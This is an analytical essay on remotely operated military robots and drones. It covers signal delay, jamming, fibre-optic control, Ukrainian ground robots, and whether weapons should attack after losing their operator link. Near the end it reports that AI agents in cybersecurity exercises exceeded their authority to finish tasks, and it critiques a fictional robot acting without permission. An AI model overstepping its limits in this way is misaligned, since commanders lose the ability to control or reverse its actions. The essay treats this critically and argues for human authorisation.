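Every step adds delay, and steps 3 and 6 can also fail completely. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays on a real wireless network of about 100 ms for signals to a test vehicle and 300 ms for signals back. Links through geostationary satellites are slower. These satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and back down, and each cycle needs two such trips. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, uses satellites about 550 km up, which cuts the travel time to a few milliseconds. But the network adds more delay, and Air&Cosmos' *Connectivité sur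 le front* reports complaints from the Ukrainian front that the total is still far too long.

A drone flying at 30 metres a second with a 250 ms delay travels 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 metres before a command takes effect. With the delays measured on the test vehicle, the drone would already be 9 metres beyond the point shown on the screen, and would fly another 3 metres before the command arrived. An operator who took 400 ms to react would add 12 metres, for a total of 24.

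Delay affects slow machines much less. A ground robot moving at 15 km/h covers 4.2 metres a second, so it travels only 1.7 metres during the same 400 ms link delay. But delay is still a problem when the operator aims the robot's gun, as it is with the drone. If a man is walking across the robot's view at 1.5 metres a second and the picture is 300 ms old, he is 45 cm from where the operator sees him, which is about the width of his body.

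Teleoperated robots have to compress their video because raw video contains so much data. Video of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames a second, needs 1,280 × 720 × 24 × 30, or about 664 million bits a second. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Starlink terminals in Ukraine often provide as little as 10 million bits a second, so the robot would have to shrink its video about 66-fold. Compression software does this mainly by sending the changes between frames instead of every full frame, so if the link drops some data, the errors can persist until the next full frame. An engineer can also send fewer frames, lower the resolution or use fewer colours, but each of these removes information the operator may need.

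### What delay and poor pictures do to driving and aiming

Delay makes a robot harder to control because the operator is correcting errors from an out-of-date image. Suppose the robot drifts left and the operator steers right. The screen still shows the robot on the left after it has returned to the middle of the road, so the operator keeps steering right and it overshoots. The operator then makes a larger correction to the left, and the robot starts to weave.

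*Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, collects results from earlier experiments. The table gives some of those results.

| Condition | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 170 ms | Simulated driving | Significantly worse control of the vehicle |
| Delay raised from 8 to 225 ms | Moving a pointer to a target | 64% more time, 214% more errors |
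| Delay above about 1 second | Remote control in general | Operators make one move, then wait to see its result |
| 30 frames a second cut to 7.5 | Driving a ground vehicle | No measurable loss |
| 2 or 4 frames a second | Driving a ground robot | Slower driving and more effort, but no significant rise in navigation errors |
| Below 3 frames a second | Remote control in general | Almost impossible |

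These experiments are old, but newer ones give similar thresholds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with delays from 0 to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain recordings showed signs of a heavier workload between 100 and 200 ms, so operators may already be working harder at delays too short to noticeably worsen their driving. The paper suggests 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, because neither speed nor the brain signals changed significantly between 400 and 500 ms. That inference is weak, because an experiment with ten people can easily miss a real difference, and driving was already significantly worse well below 400 ms.

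Control can also fail suddenly as delay increases. In 180 simulated runs, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that lane keeping was reliable when the video was less than 150 ms late and failed rapidly between 150 and 225 ms. The driver was a simple automatic controller, though, and couldn't adapt as people can, for example by slowing down.

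Aiming is more sensitive to delay than driving is. *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) cites a study of a shooting game in which delay barely affected players' movement, but even 100 ms clearly reduced their shooting accuracy. Frame rate also affects aiming. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) cites another study in which players performed up to seven times worse at 4 frames a second than at 30. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007), which covers more than 50 studies, puts the threshold for many tasks at about 15 frames a second, with acceptable results at about 10. A link that is good enough for driving a robot that delivers ammunition may therefore not be good enough for aiming a weapon.

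No single delay limit is safe for every robot. *Am I Playing Better Now?* (2025) notes that reported delay thresholds in games range from 23 to 500 ms, with faster games affected by smaller delays. An unpredictable delay can be worse than a longer constant one, because operators can learn to allow for a constant delay. When they can't predict the delay, they tend to steer too far and repeat commands, according to Chen, Haas and colleagues.

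Chen, Haas and colleagues report that drivers with a narrow view find it harder to judge speed, the time left before a collision, and where a sharp bend begins. A wide-angle lens shows more of the scene but makes objects look smaller and can cause motion sickness. A fixed camera can also hide a slope, because it tilts with the robot. Operators at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico saw evenly sloping ground as level until their vehicles rolled over.

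A predictive display can partly compensate for the delay by showing the operator a simulated robot that responds to commands at once. In one experiment, people using such a display finished a course 17% faster and had a fifth as many collisions. But the display also showed distances to obstacles in three dimensions, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. A predictive display can simulate the robot's own movement well, but it can't show unexpected changes around the robot, such as a child stepping into the road, until the delayed video arrives.

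### How a radio link fails

The radio waves that carry video travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. On flat, empty ground, the limit in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With one antenna on a 9-metre mast and the other on a robot at a height of 1 metre, the limit is 4.1 × (3 + 1), or about 16 km. With the same mast and a drone at 100 metres, it is about 53 km.

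Hills, trees and buildings usually block the signal sooner. Many of Ukraine's early ground robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), but their supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the area that enemy drones patrol. Units extend the range by relaying the signal through a flying drone or switching to satellite. A drone diving at a target may also lose its signal in the last few seconds if it drops behind a treeline.

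Jamming means transmitting noise on the receiver's frequency. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If an operator's transmitter is 10 km from a robot and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal is 10² = 100 times stronger when it reaches the robot. Operators can respond with directional antennas or with radios that hop between frequencies. The Modern War Institute reports that Ukrainian workshops change frequencies and software as new Russian jammers appear, and that Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian robots.

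Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. That may be true where a hill stands between the robot and the jammer, but hills can also block the operator's signal. Most hills don't block satellite links, but Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated systems to flood the frequencies that Starlink terminals receive.

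A transmitter also gives away its position. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. Operators can put the antenna some distance away and connect it by cable, but an enemy can also find them by following a drone home or watching for vehicles bringing batteries. Operators a few kilometres from the target may still be in danger. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week while Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, was hunting behind the front.

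The owner of a communications link can also cut it. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, Musk cut off the unauthorised Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using. According to WSFL-TV's *Elon Musk flipped a switch*, Russian ground robots stopped and soldiers had to carry supplies instead.

Ukraine had a similar failure in October 2026, when drones began losing Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that terminals began disconnecting without warning above 160 km/h and that the restriction ended a week later. Ukrainian officials quoted in NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* said connections at first failed at speeds as low as 40 mph (64 km/h). At that limit, the drone flying at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) would have lost its operator. One commander said he lost more than $1 million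 worth of drones and stopped nearly all operations for three days. The White House denied any change to the service, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a slowdown had "sort of happened".

### What fibre-optic control costs

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a reel of thin glass fibre as it flies. Video and commands travel along the fibre as light, so a radio jammer can't affect them, and the drone sends out no radio signal for an enemy to locate. The fibre also works behind a hill and at ground level, so the operator can keep a clear picture until impact. Light takes only about 0.1 ms to travel 20 km through glass.

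The first drawback of the fibre is its weight. Ordinary coated fibre weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 km weighs about 0.7 kg and 20 km about 1.4 kg, not counting the reel. A small attack drone can carry only a few kilograms, so a longer fibre means a smaller warhead or a shorter flight. The drone also can't fly farther than its fibre reaches. Lengths of 10 to 20 km have been common in Ukraine, and both sides have used longer ones.

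The fibre is less likely to snag while the drone flies forward, because it comes off the reel and lies still instead of dragging behind. But it can catch in the propellers when the drone turns back, rub against branches or wires, or break when a vehicle drives over it. If it breaks, the operator loses control of a drone that has no backup radio. The enemy can also follow the fibre back towards the launch point. Even so, Kirichenko reports that Russia's fibre-optic drones have extended the dangerous area deep into the Ukrainian rear, so these drawbacks are evidently acceptable for a cheap weapon on a one-way flight.

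### Bomb-disposal robots and the Uran-9

Teleoperation has often failed even in bomb disposal, which seems ideal for it because the robot moves slowly, the target usually stays still and the operator has time to think. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a Talon bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He once took nearly 40 minutes to move it down a shallow ravine, switching between four grainy camera views, while the rest of his team waited in the open. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its link around buildings and ditches, and the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. This is one man's recollection, but earlier research also found robots unreliable. Chen, Haas and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis of 15 ground robots that typically ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures.

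If failures occur at a constant average rate of one every 20 hours, the chance of completing a 12-hour mission without one is e^(−12/20), or about 55%. At one every 6 hours, the chance is about 14%.

Russia tested an armed robot, the Uran-9, in Syria in 2018. It is a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and its operator sits in a separate truck. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference that year. Operators lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its designers had expected a control range of several kilometres, but among buildings it was only 300 to 500 metres. The cannon sometimes fired late or not at all, and the robot couldn't shoot accurately on the move.

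Anisimov's account is credible because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon. Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019, after its makers said they had corrected the problems. The Syrian results show how far a robot's control range in a town can fall below its design range, though they don't show what a robot with better radios could do.

### Predator and Reaper aircraft

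The American Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are the best-known remotely controlled armed machines. A pilot and a sensor operator can fly one over Afghanistan from a base in Nevada. The satellite delay makes landing dangerous, so a second crew near the runway usually handles take-off and landing by direct radio.

A 2014 *Washington Post* investigation found that more than 400 large American military drones had been in major accidents since 2001, and that nearly half of the Air Force's Predators had been in one. Causes included mechanical faults and pilot error as well as lost links. The crashes killed no pilots because none were on board, which is the main attraction of remote control.

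Remote control also lets a crew wait before firing. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may have seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb. A drone crew is in no danger from the car, so it can follow the driver home and watch who comes out. But waiting helps only if the crew interprets the pictures correctly. On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew watched three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for more than three hours, described the passengers as likely fighters, and played down signs that children were present. Helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed up to 23 civilians. The US military's investigation blamed the Predator crew's inaccurate reports, among other failures.

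### Ukrainian ground robots in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has by far the largest record of ground robots in war. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) cites the defence ministry's count of 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Most delivered supplies. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, Bidochko reports that only 2% of the robots' tasks were combat.

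These totals can't give a failure rate because they largely leave out failures. Units log each successful mission and earn points that they can exchange for equipment. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. At that rate, 1,000 successful deliveries would need about 5,000 attempts.

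Losses are heavy on both sides. Bidochko cites a robot manufacturer as saying that one Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five robots a day. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and late November 2026. The ministry checked these hits on video but has an interest in a high total.

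Armies accept such losses because a destroyed robot usually means losing only money and work. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre trip. If each robot has a 20% chance of getting through, which commanders would not accept for a stretcher team, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%.

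It is less clear how many lives robots save overall. Modern War Institute says the Ukrainian General Staff reported that robots have *reduced* casualties by up to 30%, but Bidochko describes this figure as a 2024 model's estimate of what systematic use *could* achieve. The best units are also unusual. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, while UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%.

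Combat results vary more. Kirichenko reports that a single robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025, returning every 48 hours for maintenance and ammunition. An assault is harder than holding a fixed position because operators must fight while driving the robots across unfamiliar ground under fire. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes Russian reports that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots into an attack near Lyman in late October 2026, and that drones destroyed all of them. Ukraine has not confirmed the attack or its outcome. If the reports are accurate, the operators faced most of the problems above at once, with low cameras, many links to maintain, and enemy drones overhead.

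### How many people does each robot need?

Teleoperating a robot moves people out of danger but doesn't necessarily reduce the number needed. Chen, Haas and colleagues describe an American demonstration in the early 2000s in which one soldier could manage several ground vehicles in calm conditions but only one during an attack. Bidochko reports that in Ukraine each additional drone still generally requires another operator.

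Repairs and planning require additional people. Drone battalions in Ukrainian brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people, according to the Modern War Institute. In 2011, the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took 168 people, including maintenance crews and analysts who study the video.

Software that handles routine driving could let one person supervise more machines, but this advantage disappears if several need help at once. Suppose one operator supervises five robots, and each needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more need attention at any given moment is only about 8%. But if a jammer or an ambush affects the whole group, all five may need attention at once.

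### The operator's condition

Teleoperation is tiring even from a safe place. The operator must keep track of the map, the robot's condition and the wider battle while working out a three-dimensional scene from a flat picture. Ukrainian supply missions can require hours of continuous control, and one evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 took more than 12 hours. Operating from a moving vehicle is worse. In a demonstration with American operators, finding targets this way became almost impossible, according to Chen, Haas and colleagues. They also tended to steer the robot too far when their own vehicle turned one way and the robot had to turn the other.

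Predator and Reaper crews have mostly blamed their stress on long hours, rotating shifts and too few staff. But some have to watch people die on a screen, often after following them for days, and then drive home to their families. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2014 that 4.3% of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators they surveyed had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder at a clinical level, compared with estimates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of American drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental-health problems after adjusting for differences such as age.

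The available evidence shows that distance doesn't fully protect drone crews, but it doesn't support the claim that they suffer more than other troops. The true rates may be higher, because an operator who admits to symptoms may fear losing the right to fly. These studies cover an air force working from secure bases, so they provide little evidence about Ukrainian operators, who can be watching a killing while hiding from a drone.

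People also disagree about whether distance makes killing easier. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that soldiers find it harder to kill the closer they are to the victim. In 2010 Philip Alston, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, warned that killing by screen could create a "PlayStation mentality". Others argue that a drone crew 10,000 km away may see a man more clearly than a bomber pilot directly overhead would. The crew may have watched him play with his children before the strike, and it usually has to keep watching afterwards to count the dead.

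Both sides may be right about different jobs. Watching one person on camera for a week probably makes it harder for an operator to kill them, while seeing a blurred shape for ten seconds probably doesn't. Rates of psychological injury can't settle the question, since someone can kill easily and suffer for it later. A direct test would compare how often remote crews and soldiers near the target refuse to fire in similar situations, but armed forces don't publish such figures.

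### What should a robot do when the link breaks?

Link loss is the interruption of the connection between operator and robot. Designers have to decide in advance what the robot will do when this happens, and each choice suits some missions better than others.

| Setting | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A bomb-disposal robot on quiet ground | On an open road, the robot becomes an easy target |
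| Return | A drone with enough fuel and a safe route | Jamming may also block GPS, and the route may lead the enemy to the operator |
| Loiter | An aircraft that expects the link to recover soon | It uses fuel and stays exposed |
| Self-disable | A weapon that the enemy might capture | A brief fault destroys a working machine, and an explosion may hurt bystanders |
| Continue | A supply robot on a known route | Nobody can change its orders if conditions change |

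A robot also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. If the Uran-9 had turned back after every ten-second interruption, it might never have reached its destination, but driving on at 10 km/h through a one-minute interruption would have taken it 167 metres with nobody in control. Designers therefore often program several responses in sequence. An aircraft might circle for some minutes, then fly home, and finally crash in an empty area if it runs short of fuel.

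A preset route can fail too. In September 2009, an armed Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding to its operators and flew towards the border. An American fighter shot at it before it could leave Afghan airspace.

Better navigation software makes it safer for a robot to keep moving after it loses contact with its operator. UA.News reports that a Ukrainian robot drove nearly 20 km without operator input on a combat mission, after soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model. The soldiers said this would let the robot keep working if Starlink failed. An armed robot could use the same software to keep moving with its gun locked until an operator reconnects.

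## Should a robot be allowed to attack when its operator cannot reach it?

A robot that keeps its gun locked until an operator reconnects can't attack the wrong person while it waits, but the enemy can then protect a vehicle by jamming the area around it. Letting the robot finish an attack on a target that a person marked a few seconds earlier solves most of this problem. The case for letting it search for its own target is much weaker.

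### Four arguments for letting the robot attack

Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, explains that these weapons appeal to armed forces because they can, in theory, work without a constant link to an operator, go where it is too dangerous to send soldiers, act faster and make up for a shortage of troops. The case is strongest for an army like Ukraine's, which has fewer soldiers than its enemy and fights under heavy jamming. If its robots hold fire, a truck of shells that gets through today can kill Ukrainian soldiers tomorrow. But the arguments from jamming, scale, speed and competition justify different amounts of autonomy.

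Jamming is mostly a reason to let software steer. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a range of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses 300 metres in 10 seconds, so if the operator marks the target before the drone enters that range, the software has to work alone only for those 10 seconds.

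Other jammers cover much larger areas, including a strip about 60 km wide along the Russian border. A drone can cross such an area by comparing its camera picture with stored satellite images. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a simpler method, a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target as usual. Software would have to choose the target only if the jamming reached so far that nobody could mark one. Even then, a fibre-optic drone might get through if the target was within range of its cable.

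The shortage of operators justifies automating the flying, which takes up most of their time. Suppose an attack takes 25 minutes of flying and 5 minutes of checking the target. An operator who does both can make two attacks an hour. If software does the flying and the drones arrive one at a time, the same operator can make 12. Removing the check would allow even more attacks, but nobody would check what each drone was about to hit. Automation also makes it easier to find operators, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. However, several drones may still arrive at once, and a small quadcopter can't hover for long while it waits for the operator to check its target.

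Speed is a good argument for automatic defence against incoming weapons, including missiles. An attack drone that appears 300 metres from a trench will arrive in 10 seconds. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, proposes placing sentry drones in front of the trench that would launch themselves at it. If a sentry drone hit the wrong target, it would usually destroy another machine rather than kill someone. But a supply truck 50 km behind the front won't kill anyone in the next 10 seconds, so the army can usually spend a minute checking it. Speed does justify automatic steering towards a moving truck, because CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

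According to the argument from competition, an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. The incentive is real, but its strength depends on the other three arguments. An enemy who drops human approval gains only where approval was slowing or blocking his attacks. If a drone with a human-marked target would have hit the same truck, he gains very little. An army facing such an enemy needs defences against his drones and may want to develop similar software in case it proves much more effective, but it doesn't have to copy his rules before anyone has shown that they work better.

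### How much does terminal guidance improve hit rates?

The most commonly quoted figures come from Bondar's report, which puts the success rate of drone attacks at about 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. She based these rates on agreement among people she interviewed at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not on a controlled trial. Some of those companies sell the software.

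The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that small FPV drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, typically succeed in 10 to 15% of missions. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so software that succeeds 70 to 80% of the time does so 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as they do, rather than four times. The early users may not have been typical either. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If commanders gave them to their best crews or saved them for easier targets, part of the improvement came from the crews or the targets rather than the software.

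CSIS also reports that one or two guided drones can do work that used to take eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since one hit takes about 8 drones on average at 12% (1 ÷ 0.12) and 1.3 at 75%. But a hit doesn't always destroy the target. The software usually gets a drone to a tank or trench, but not necessarily to its weakest point.

Sources from 2026 show that the technology has spread but add little to the measurements. According to Trench Art, AI guidance became common on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026. A single defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance, but gave no hit rate. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeats the CSIS figures. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training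 AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim that AI makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, without explaining the basis for the figure.

Pilots disagree about how well terminal guidance works. One told Reuters that he could not have hit an apparent tank about 20 km away without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". Terminal guidance very probably helps, but a fourfold improvement is much less certain. The guidance takes over at the point where jamming and delay do the most damage, and Ukraine keeps buying more of it.

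The CSIS comparison can't support letting software choose targets, however large the improvement is. In the attacks it describes, an operator had already confirmed the target, so the rates measure how often drones hit that target and not whether it was the right one.

### Which drones have chosen their own targets?

The best-documented recent case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Russian operators sent a small drone to a particular petrol station. Software then chose a target there, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians.

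Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia computers in Russian drones of this type, and no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas don't prove much, because a drone could have followed a programmed route. The better evidence came from drones that hadn't exploded. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), their data was unencrypted, so investigators could see which objects the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The drone that killed the three people did explode, so part of the account of its behaviour is inferred from the others. Bondar calls the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, if the findings hold up.

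The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, overstates the drone's autonomy, because people chose the petrol station. The choice of tank wasn't the immediate cause of the deaths either, since the drone hit a building, which a remotely piloted drone can also do. The case still matters because it is good evidence that Russia has let software make the final choice of target in a city.

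Evidence about other weapons is weaker. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the V2U and another Russian drone, the MS001, carry the same kind of Nvidia computer. A drone needs such a computer to choose targets but can also use one to navigate without GPS, so finding the computer doesn't show what it was used for. On the Ukrainian side, Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, reports that the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones may have killed people in a battlefield test about two years earlier. This manufacturer's account does not document an attack.

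A weapon's advertised abilities can also differ from how soldiers use it. Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. But in УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the systems now at the front largely keep a human in the loop. The operator picks the target, and the Hornet's software finishes the attack if a steep dive breaks its Starlink connection. The figure of 10,000 Hornets therefore doesn't measure how often software chooses the target.

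In March 2025, Bondar said that "killer robots" weren't deployed in Ukraine, Nover reported in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The Zaporizhzhia attack suggests that this has since changed, at least on an experimental scale.

### Why a robot can afford to hold fire

A soldier who waits to be sure that an approaching man is armed may be killed, whereas a robot that waits may be destroyed, which costs money. Blanchard lists cheapness among the attractions of autonomous weapons because an army can afford to lose them. That also makes it easier for the army to let them hold fire. Under the deferral rule described earlier, the less an army stands to lose by waiting, the more certain software must be of its target before it may attack alone.

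This argument is weaker when waiting could get people killed. If a machine-gun robot guarding a trench holds fire, the soldiers behind it may die. A rocket launcher preparing to fire may kill people elsewhere if the robot doesn't attack it. But for most attacks on parked trucks and supply convoys, the risk of waiting is that the target may escape and have to be found again.

Letting a robot attack automatically after it loses its link also lets the enemy decide when human supervision ends. They could switch on a jammer beside a crowded market, wait for a drone to choose the wrong vehicle, and publish the video. Friendly jamming or a satellite network fault, such as another Starshield disruption, could also end supervision by accident and leave the weapon to choose its own targets.

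If every weapon holds fire when jammed, the enemy will put a jammer on every valuable truck. With terminal guidance, the weapon steers itself to a target the operator has already chosen, so jamming in the last few seconds neither stops the attack nor changes its target.

### Three designs between remote control and full autonomy

These designs differ mainly in what the human knows when approving the attack.

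| Design | What the human knew | What the software does alone | What can change before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives itself and a human fires | The target and its surroundings, from live video | Drives and avoids obstacles | Only what happens during the link delay and the projectile's flight |
| A human marks the target and software makes the final approach | The target and its surroundings when marked | Tracks the target and steers, usually for seconds | The target moves, people approach, or the software loses track |
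| A human approves an area, a time limit and a target type | What intelligence suggested before launch | Searches, selects and attacks | Almost everything, including whether a lawful target is still there |

In The Fourth Law's system, the pilot marks a truck by finding it in a zoomed part of the video and flipping a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the truck while another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. With VGI-9, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly if the link holds.

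It can be hard to tell from outside whether a drone is attacking a target its operator marked or searching for one itself. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukrainian long-range drones analyse live video on their final approach to identify military equipment. If the operator chose a particular vehicle, the software is only finding it again, but if the operator chose only a place, the software is selecting the target.

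Limits on area and target type help only if they exclude what the weapon must not hit. In Zaporizhzhia the area was apparently a single petrol station and the type was probably a propane tank, but even these narrow limits couldn't exclude the people nearby. Type is also only a rough guide to whether a target is lawful. The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes software that recognises infantry, minivans, trucks and several other categories. A truck could be carrying shells or furniture, and a camera may not be able to tell which once the doors are closed.

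### One truck, 20 seconds later and two hours later

Suppose an operator watches soldiers unload shells from a parked army truck. The attack drone is 600 metres away, flying at 30 metres a second. The operator marks the truck, and the link fails immediately. The drone will hit the truck in 20 seconds.

In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres. If the explosion is dangerous within 10 metres, the operator needs to check that nobody who should be spared is within 40 metres of the truck. In open country, one look at a clear picture can be enough. A car at 50 km/h could come from about 280 metres away, so the operator must check the road as well. The software could also lose the truck behind a tree and lock on to a similar one, so it should break off the attack if its track becomes doubtful. Despite these risks, the authorisation still fits the scene fairly well.

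Now suppose a scout drone films the same truck, but the attack drone must fly 216 km to reach it, which takes two hours at the same speed. If its link fails at launch, nobody can update the order. A person can walk 10.8 km in two hours, so a picture taken at launch can't show who will be near the truck when the drone arrives.

The truck has probably left. If such trucks stay for 30 minutes on average and leave at a constant rate, the chance that this one is still there after 120 minutes is e^(−120/30), or about 2%, compared with 99% after 20 seconds. The drone has not tracked the truck continuously, so when it arrives, its software can only look for a truck of the same type. In effect, the order to attack one truck becomes an order to attack any that looks like it. If that model is common in the area, a match will probably be a different truck, perhaps carrying wounded soldiers or a farmer's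 grain.

The three designs handle the short gap differently. If only a human can fire, the drone holds fire and the truck may escape. If a human has already marked the truck as the target, the drone completes the attack. If a human has approved only an area and a type of target, the drone would probably hit the right truck, but only because no other truck had time to arrive.

After two hours, only the approval by area and type still allows an attack, and by then it is the least reliable. An expiry time would help, but approval would have to expire after about 90 seconds to keep the chance that the truck is still there above 95%. Approval to attack a fixed radar station could last far longer, although people would still come and go around it.

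Even after a long gap in contact, an operator can sometimes still decide whether to attack. The drone could fly by itself for two hours, reconnect near the truck and show an operator a fresh picture. If it can't reconnect, it can return or crash somewhere empty.

### Does meaningful human command solve the problem?

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the debate should move from controlling a machine's actions to commanding it. They start from mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A robot would receive the same kind of order. They favor this approach because control over a continuous link is easy to disrupt, and because requiring direct human control gives up the speed that armies want AI for.

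S. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a more restrictive idea. In her version, a commander issues "advance control directives", which set out well-defined actions that a weapon may take in various situations. They are modelled on the documents in which patients state what medical care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues allow the machine more initiative in pursuing the commander's purpose.

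They illustrate this with a fictional ground robot that is taking a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander orders it to stay hidden and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way around adds 7%. The robot's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves the detour when the message finally arrives.

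Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting for an answer could kill the patient. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a commander tells an armed robot to attack vehicles within 5 km of a crossroads and to ask before attacking any farther away. It finds one at 7 km, can't reach the commander, and fires because attacking serves the mission's purpose. A commander can cancel a detour halfway but can't undo an attack. The AI agents that exceeded their authority in cybersecurity exercises also put finishing the task ahead of staying within their limits.

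Sceptics can find further support in the paper. It revises a 2020 assessment by Bunker, who judged that mutual trust did not apply to machines and gave mixed answers on whether they could share a commander's understanding, follow intent or use initiative. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust but change the mixed answers to a qualified or full yes, largely on the basis of their fictional story, which can't show that real robots understand orders. They also acknowledge that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in current approaches. A commander therefore has no established test of whether a robot has understood a mission's purpose before it leaves radio range.

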